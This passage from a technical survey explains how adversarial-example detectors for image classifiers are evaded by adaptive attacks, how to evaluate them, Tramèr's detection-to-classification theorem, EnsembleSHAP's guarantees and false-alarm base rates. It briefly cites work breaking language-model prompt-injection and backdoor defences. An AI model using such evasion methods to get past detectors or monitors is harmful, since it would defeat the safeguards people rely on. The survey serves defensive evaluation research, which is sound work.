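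A test with an informed attacker can also make a detector look stronger than it is, as the detector based on switching off units shows. In their first attempt, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into one formula and searched for a picture that satisfied both. The search worked badly because the two parts of the formula varied on very different scales, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting pictures. They then changed the formula to search for pictures the classifier got wrong whichever units were off, and 98% of attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported a 60% detection rate against an informed attacker.

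Hiding their parameters from the attacker didn't protect the detectors much either. When the attacker used separate data to train a copy of the detector with the extra class, 98% of the attacks on the copy also fooled the original. The changes to the inputs were only 4% larger than those needed without the defence. Keeping a whitelist secret may therefore help little if an attacker can construct a similar one.

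### Why informed attacks fail for the wrong reasons

The informed attacks used to test MeetSafe and ML-LOO both minimised a weighted sum of two terms, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often works poorly. The search can use much of the perturbation budget to push the detector's score very low while the classifier still labels the input correctly. A single weighting may not suit the whole search, because the balance that works at the start can be wrong near the end.

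Bryniarski and colleagues improve one condition at a time while trying not to disturb the other. Suppose a step in the direction (1, 0) helps fool the classifier, and one in the direction (−1, 1) helps evade the detector. Adding them gives (0, 1), which makes no progress against the classifier. They instead remove the part of the first direction that lies along the second, leaving (0.5, 0.5). For small steps, this moves the classifier towards the wrong answer without changing the detector's score.

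They used this to evade four detectors that nobody had broken. In every case the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the detector did worse than random guessing. One of the four planted weaknesses in the classifier so that attackers would exploit them and be detected. Its designers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded, but the new attack succeeded every time with the same budget and a 5% false positive rate. Each attack on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes on one graphics card.

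This method's success is a reason to doubt favourable results from weighted sums, but it doesn't prove that MeetSafe or ML-LOO would fail completely. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training the detector with the same kind of attack, so that it learns from inputs designed to evade it.

### How to test a detector

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to attack it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences. The designers of nearly all of them had tested against attacks that took the defence into account. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used.

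One defence added noise to a picture and flagged it if the classifier's scores changed too much. Its designers reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary picture from another class and altered the attacked picture until the classifier gave both nearly the same scores for every class. The altered picture was then not suspiciously close to a class boundary, and the classifier was not suspiciously confident about it. Detection fell to 17%, and to 0% once the attack also took the noise into account.

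The same kind of matching could defeat the detector based on SHAP signatures, which reads a single layer. Matching may be much harder with an adversarially trained classifier, where other researchers have found it difficult.

Trying to satisfy too many conditions can weaken an attack. In another case, a defence had a separate detector for each of ten classes, but only the one for the predicted class mattered. Its designers attacked it by trying to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, the defence's accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Vardhan and colleagues may have had a similar problem when they tried and failed to copy all five of ExAD's explanations.

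Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacks that are

- designed by hand for the particular defence, with earlier attacks serving only as a sanity check;
- as simple as possible, with extra components added only to solve a known problem;
- aimed at the parts of the defence that matter most; and
- guided by a formula in which a better value always means a more successful attack.

They also warn against relying on automated tools. Even AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, can't be applied directly to many detectors. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still lists tailored tests among the requirements for a proper evaluation, along with using diverse attacks and checking that each has run long enough.

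*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends combining the results of different attacks by choosing the best attack separately for each input. If one attack defeats a detector on half the inputs and another defeats it on the other half, the detector has failed on all of them, even though each attack succeeded on only half.

Newer guidance mostly repeats this advice because researchers often don't follow it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks that wholly or largely broke 12 defences for language models. It says that researchers no longer test most such defences against strong attacks tailored to them, and so evaluate them less well than they evaluated image classifiers a decade earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise calls for testing with attacks optimised against the deployed defence. *SoK* (2025),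 a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, adds that evaluations should report how a defended model behaves when no attack is present.

A test labelled "white-box" may still withhold some information from the attacker. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports detecting 84% to 90% of attacks by someone who knows the detector's design but not a secret string of bits. This test may be realistic if the defender can protect the secret, but it doesn't show what happens when the attacker knows everything, as in the formal problem above.

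### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust within a distance e can be turned into a classifier robust within e/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to use. This result covers detectors in general, whereas repeated failures of past detectors can't prove that the next one will fail.

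The classifier and its detector together form one system, D, which either rejects an input or accepts it and assigns it a class. D is robust on a clean input x with label y if it accepts x and assigns it y and, for every input within distance e of x, either rejects it or assigns it y.

Tramèr's new classifier, C, receives an input z and does the following:

1. It runs D. If D accepts z, C gives the same answer.
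2. If D rejects z, C searches every point within e/2 of z for one that D accepts, and returns that point's class.
3. If the search finds nothing, C guesses.

Suppose D is robust on x, and an attacker moves x by at most e/2 to produce z. If D accepts z, it must output y, because z is within distance e of x, so C classifies z correctly.

If D rejects z, the search can't come up empty. The clean input x lies within e/2 of z, and D accepts it. But C doesn't know where x is, so it may find some other accepted point, z′. By the triangle inequality,

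distance(x, z′) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, z′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

So z′ is also within e of x. D accepts it, and D never accepts a point that close to x under the wrong label, so it must name y. C is therefore right whatever the attacker does within e/2. ∎

An example with one feature shows why the distance has to be halved. Suppose D labels inputs from −0.1 to 0.1 as class A, rejects those between 0.1 and 1.1, and labels those from 1.1 upwards as class B. D is then robust within a distance of 1 of a clean class A input at 0. If an attacker moves that input to 0.4, C searches from −0.1 to 0.9 and correctly finds only class A. If the attacker moves it to 0.65, which is beyond the guaranteed distance of 0.5, C searches from 0.15 to 1.15 and wrongly finds only class B.

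The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by finding the nearest valid message.

The result also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust within e/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently classified point within e/2. To fool this detector with a change of size e, an attacker would need every point within e/2 of the altered input to get the same wrong class. The midpoint between the clean and altered inputs is within e/2 of both, so the robust classifier gets it right and the detector rejects the altered input. If computing time doesn't matter, robust detection is therefore easier than robust classification by a factor of two in distance.

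### What the theorem implies for a claimed detection rate

Researchers know much more about the limits of robust classifiers than about those of detectors, so Tramèr uses the theorem as a plausibility check. If a detector's claim implies a classifier far better than any known one, the claim deserves suspicion. From published error rates, the implied accuracy under attack is at least

1 − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − classifier's error rate on clean inputs

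Tramèr applied this to 14 detectors, treating their results against particular attacks as if they held against every attack of the same size. Twelve of the detectors implied a classifier better than any then available. One CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at an attack size where the best existing classifier reached 30%.

Better classifiers have appeared since, but the check is still useful. ExAD detected at least 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10, including two with a max-norm budget of 0.3, with about 1% false positives. If those figures held for every attack within that budget, and the underlying classifier were right on 90% of clean pictures, a slow classifier would exist with at least 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.15. Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached 73.71% at 8/255, which is about a fifth of that budget. Vardhan and colleagues didn't claim that ExAD's figures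 hold for every attack, and this comparison is a good reason not to assume they do.

The implied classifier would be slow, so it might exist even though nobody has found a fast one. But Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to gain much robustness by using more computing time on each input. The construction also needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and evidence suggests that the amount of training data is a major limit on robust classification. A huge unnoticed breakthrough is therefore unlikely, but not impossible.

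Results with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

The theorem also extends earlier limits on classifiers to detectors. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, the 19% limit on classifiers at a budget of 0.06 implies that a detector that accepts and correctly classifies at least 99% of clean inputs is robust on at most 19% of them at a budget of 0.12. (The proof requires doubling the budget, although one passage in Tramèr's paper halves it.) The limit doesn't apply to the detector that trusted only x₁, because that detector has too many false positives.

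The theorem concerns every input within the budget, so it does not rule out a detector that works well against attackers who are unaware of it or who lack a secret it relies on. It also does not rule out a fast detector for a task where every equally robust classifier is slow.

The proof also requires a true distance metric. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the size of the altered region, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the theorem doesn't directly cover patch detectors. It also doesn't rule out the monotonic malware detectors, because the attackers they assume can add features but not remove them.

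Passing the check proves little. Two of the 14 detectors came with claims modest enough to be plausible. One was the noise-based detector whose detection rate Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0%, and the other was an attribution-based detector by Jha and colleagues.

### Guaranteeing that altered features appear in the explanation

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove a guarantee against attackers who can alter only a few features. If such an attack changes the model's answer, at least a certain number of the altered features will be among those the explanation ranks highest. They describe this as the first guarantee against attacks that keep the explanation looking normal.

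It works for a model that makes decisions by voting. From an input with d features, the system repeatedly picks k at random, hides the rest and asks an ordinary classifier for an answer. The most common answer wins. The score of feature i is

scoreᵢ = (1/k) × Pr(a random subset contains i and votes for the winning class)

The system splits each vote for the winner equally among the k features in the subset that produced it, so the scores add up to the winner's share of the vote. The system has already collected the votes, and computing the scores from them takes about 0.03 seconds. Wang and Jia also prove that the scores rank features in the same order as Shapley values defined for the vote.

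Suppose a classifier sees a four-word film review three words at a time, and all four possible subsets vote "positive". An attacker changes word 4 to get a "negative" majority. The subset of words 1, 2 and 3 is unaffected, so the attacker has to change all three of the other votes. Word 4 is in all three subsets that now vote "negative" and scores 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.25. Each of the other words is in only two of them and scores 1/3 × 2/4 = 0.17, so the altered word necessarily has the highest score.

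In the general case, suppose the attacker alters at most T features. Let Δ be the right class's lead over some wrong class on the clean input, as a share of the votes. To overturn the lead, the attacker must change at least Δ/2 of the votes, and every subset whose vote changes contains an altered feature. The altered features together therefore gain at least Δ/(2k) in score for the wrong class.

An unaltered feature gains only from subsets it shares with an altered one. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, its gain is at most

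G = (1/k) × [C(d − 1, k − 1) − C(d − 1 − T, k − 1)] ÷ C(d, k)

Now suppose the explanation reports the m highest-scoring features, and fewer than r of the altered ones are among them. Then at least T − r + 1 altered features are missing, while at least m − r + 1 unaltered ones are present. None of the missing features can score higher than any of those present. But this is impossible if

[Δ/(2k) − (r − 1)/d + L] ÷ (T − r + 1) > H + G

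L is the sum of the T − r + 1 lowest scores for the wrong class on the clean input, and H is the (m − r + 1)th highest score for that class on the same input. The left side is the lowest average score that the altered features missing from the report can have. The subtracted term allows for the altered features in the report, each of which can gain at most 1/d. The right side is the highest score that the lowest-scoring unaltered feature in the report can have.

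The guaranteed number is the largest r for which this inequality, or a second one that bounds the unaltered features' gains together, holds for every wrong class. A larger lead helps. Hiding more of the input also helps, because altered and unaltered features then share fewer subsets. In practice the system samples subsets instead of trying them all, so Wang and Jia use statistical bounds on the scores, with a default confidence of 99%.

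### What the guarantee covers

For pictures, Wang and Jia treated each patch of 14 × 14 pixels as a feature, hid 95% of the patches in each subset and used 10,000 subsets per picture. The explanation consisted of the top 5% of patches. The last three columns show the average share of altered patches guaranteed to be in that top 5%. ImageNette and ImageNet-100 are subsets of ImageNet with 10 and 100 classes.

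| Pictures | Accuracy without an attack | 1 altered patch | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

Some of these successes may be automatic. One patch appears in only 5% of the subsets, so altering it can't overturn a lead of more than about 10 percentage points. Five patches appear in about 23%, which is enough to overturn a lead of roughly 45 points. Where the lead is too large for an attack on that many patches to succeed, the guarantee holds because there is no successful attack to detect. The averages cover all test pictures, so the rates may be lower for pictures whose classification an attacker could change.

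The method also did well against real attacks on text. After a backdoor attack on film reviews, the five highest-scoring words included 89% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values computed on the underlying classifier. After an attack that replaced words with synonyms, deleting the highest-scoring 10% of words changed the system's answer 98% of the time.

The guarantee applies to an attacker who knows the whole system and can change the T features in any way. But it doesn't cover faint noise spread over every patch, which most of the image-classifier attacks in the earlier sections use. It also applies only when the system's answer differs from the one it gave on the clean input. The defender needs that clean input to compute the guarantee, and so can't certify a suspicious picture whose original is unknown.

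EnsembleSHAP reports its top features for every input, attacked or not, without flagging any input as an attack. It therefore isn't a detector either, and has no false positive rate. An analyst who already knows that an answer is wrong can use the report to look for the cause, though most of the reported patches may not be part of the attack.

A defender could compare the reported features with a whitelist. Within the limits of the guarantee, if an attacker altered only untrusted features, at least one of them would appear in the report. This would make the explanation much harder to manipulate. The check wouldn't stop someone who altered trusted features, for example with patterned glasses over the eyes. The network in the table is also less accurate, getting 28% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong before any attack, while ordinary networks classify nearly all of them correctly.

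### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector that no attacker can evade may raise too many false alarms to be useful. AmI, UnMask, CausAdv on CIFAR-10 and MeetSafe all have false positive rates of about 10%. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector with that rate raises about 1,000 false alarms for each attack, so at least 99.9% of its alarms are false.

In general, if p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, then

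share of alarms that are real = (detection rate × p) ÷ [detection rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)]

With a detection rate of 90% and p = 1/10,000, this gives the following results.

| False positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

At a 10% false positive rate, even perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.09% to 0.10%. Carlini and Wagner suggest that researchers report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, which makes detectors easier to compare. With attacks this rare, a 1% rate would still produce more than a hundred false alarms for every real one.

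The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one input in ten were adversarial, half the alarms at a 10% false positive rate would be real. The consequences of each alarm matter too. Asking a flagged user for a password may be a minor inconvenience, but locking out a thousand people to stop one impostor probably isn't acceptable. If a guard spent 30 seconds checking each flagged face, screening 10,000 visitors would take more than eight hours and find at most one attack.
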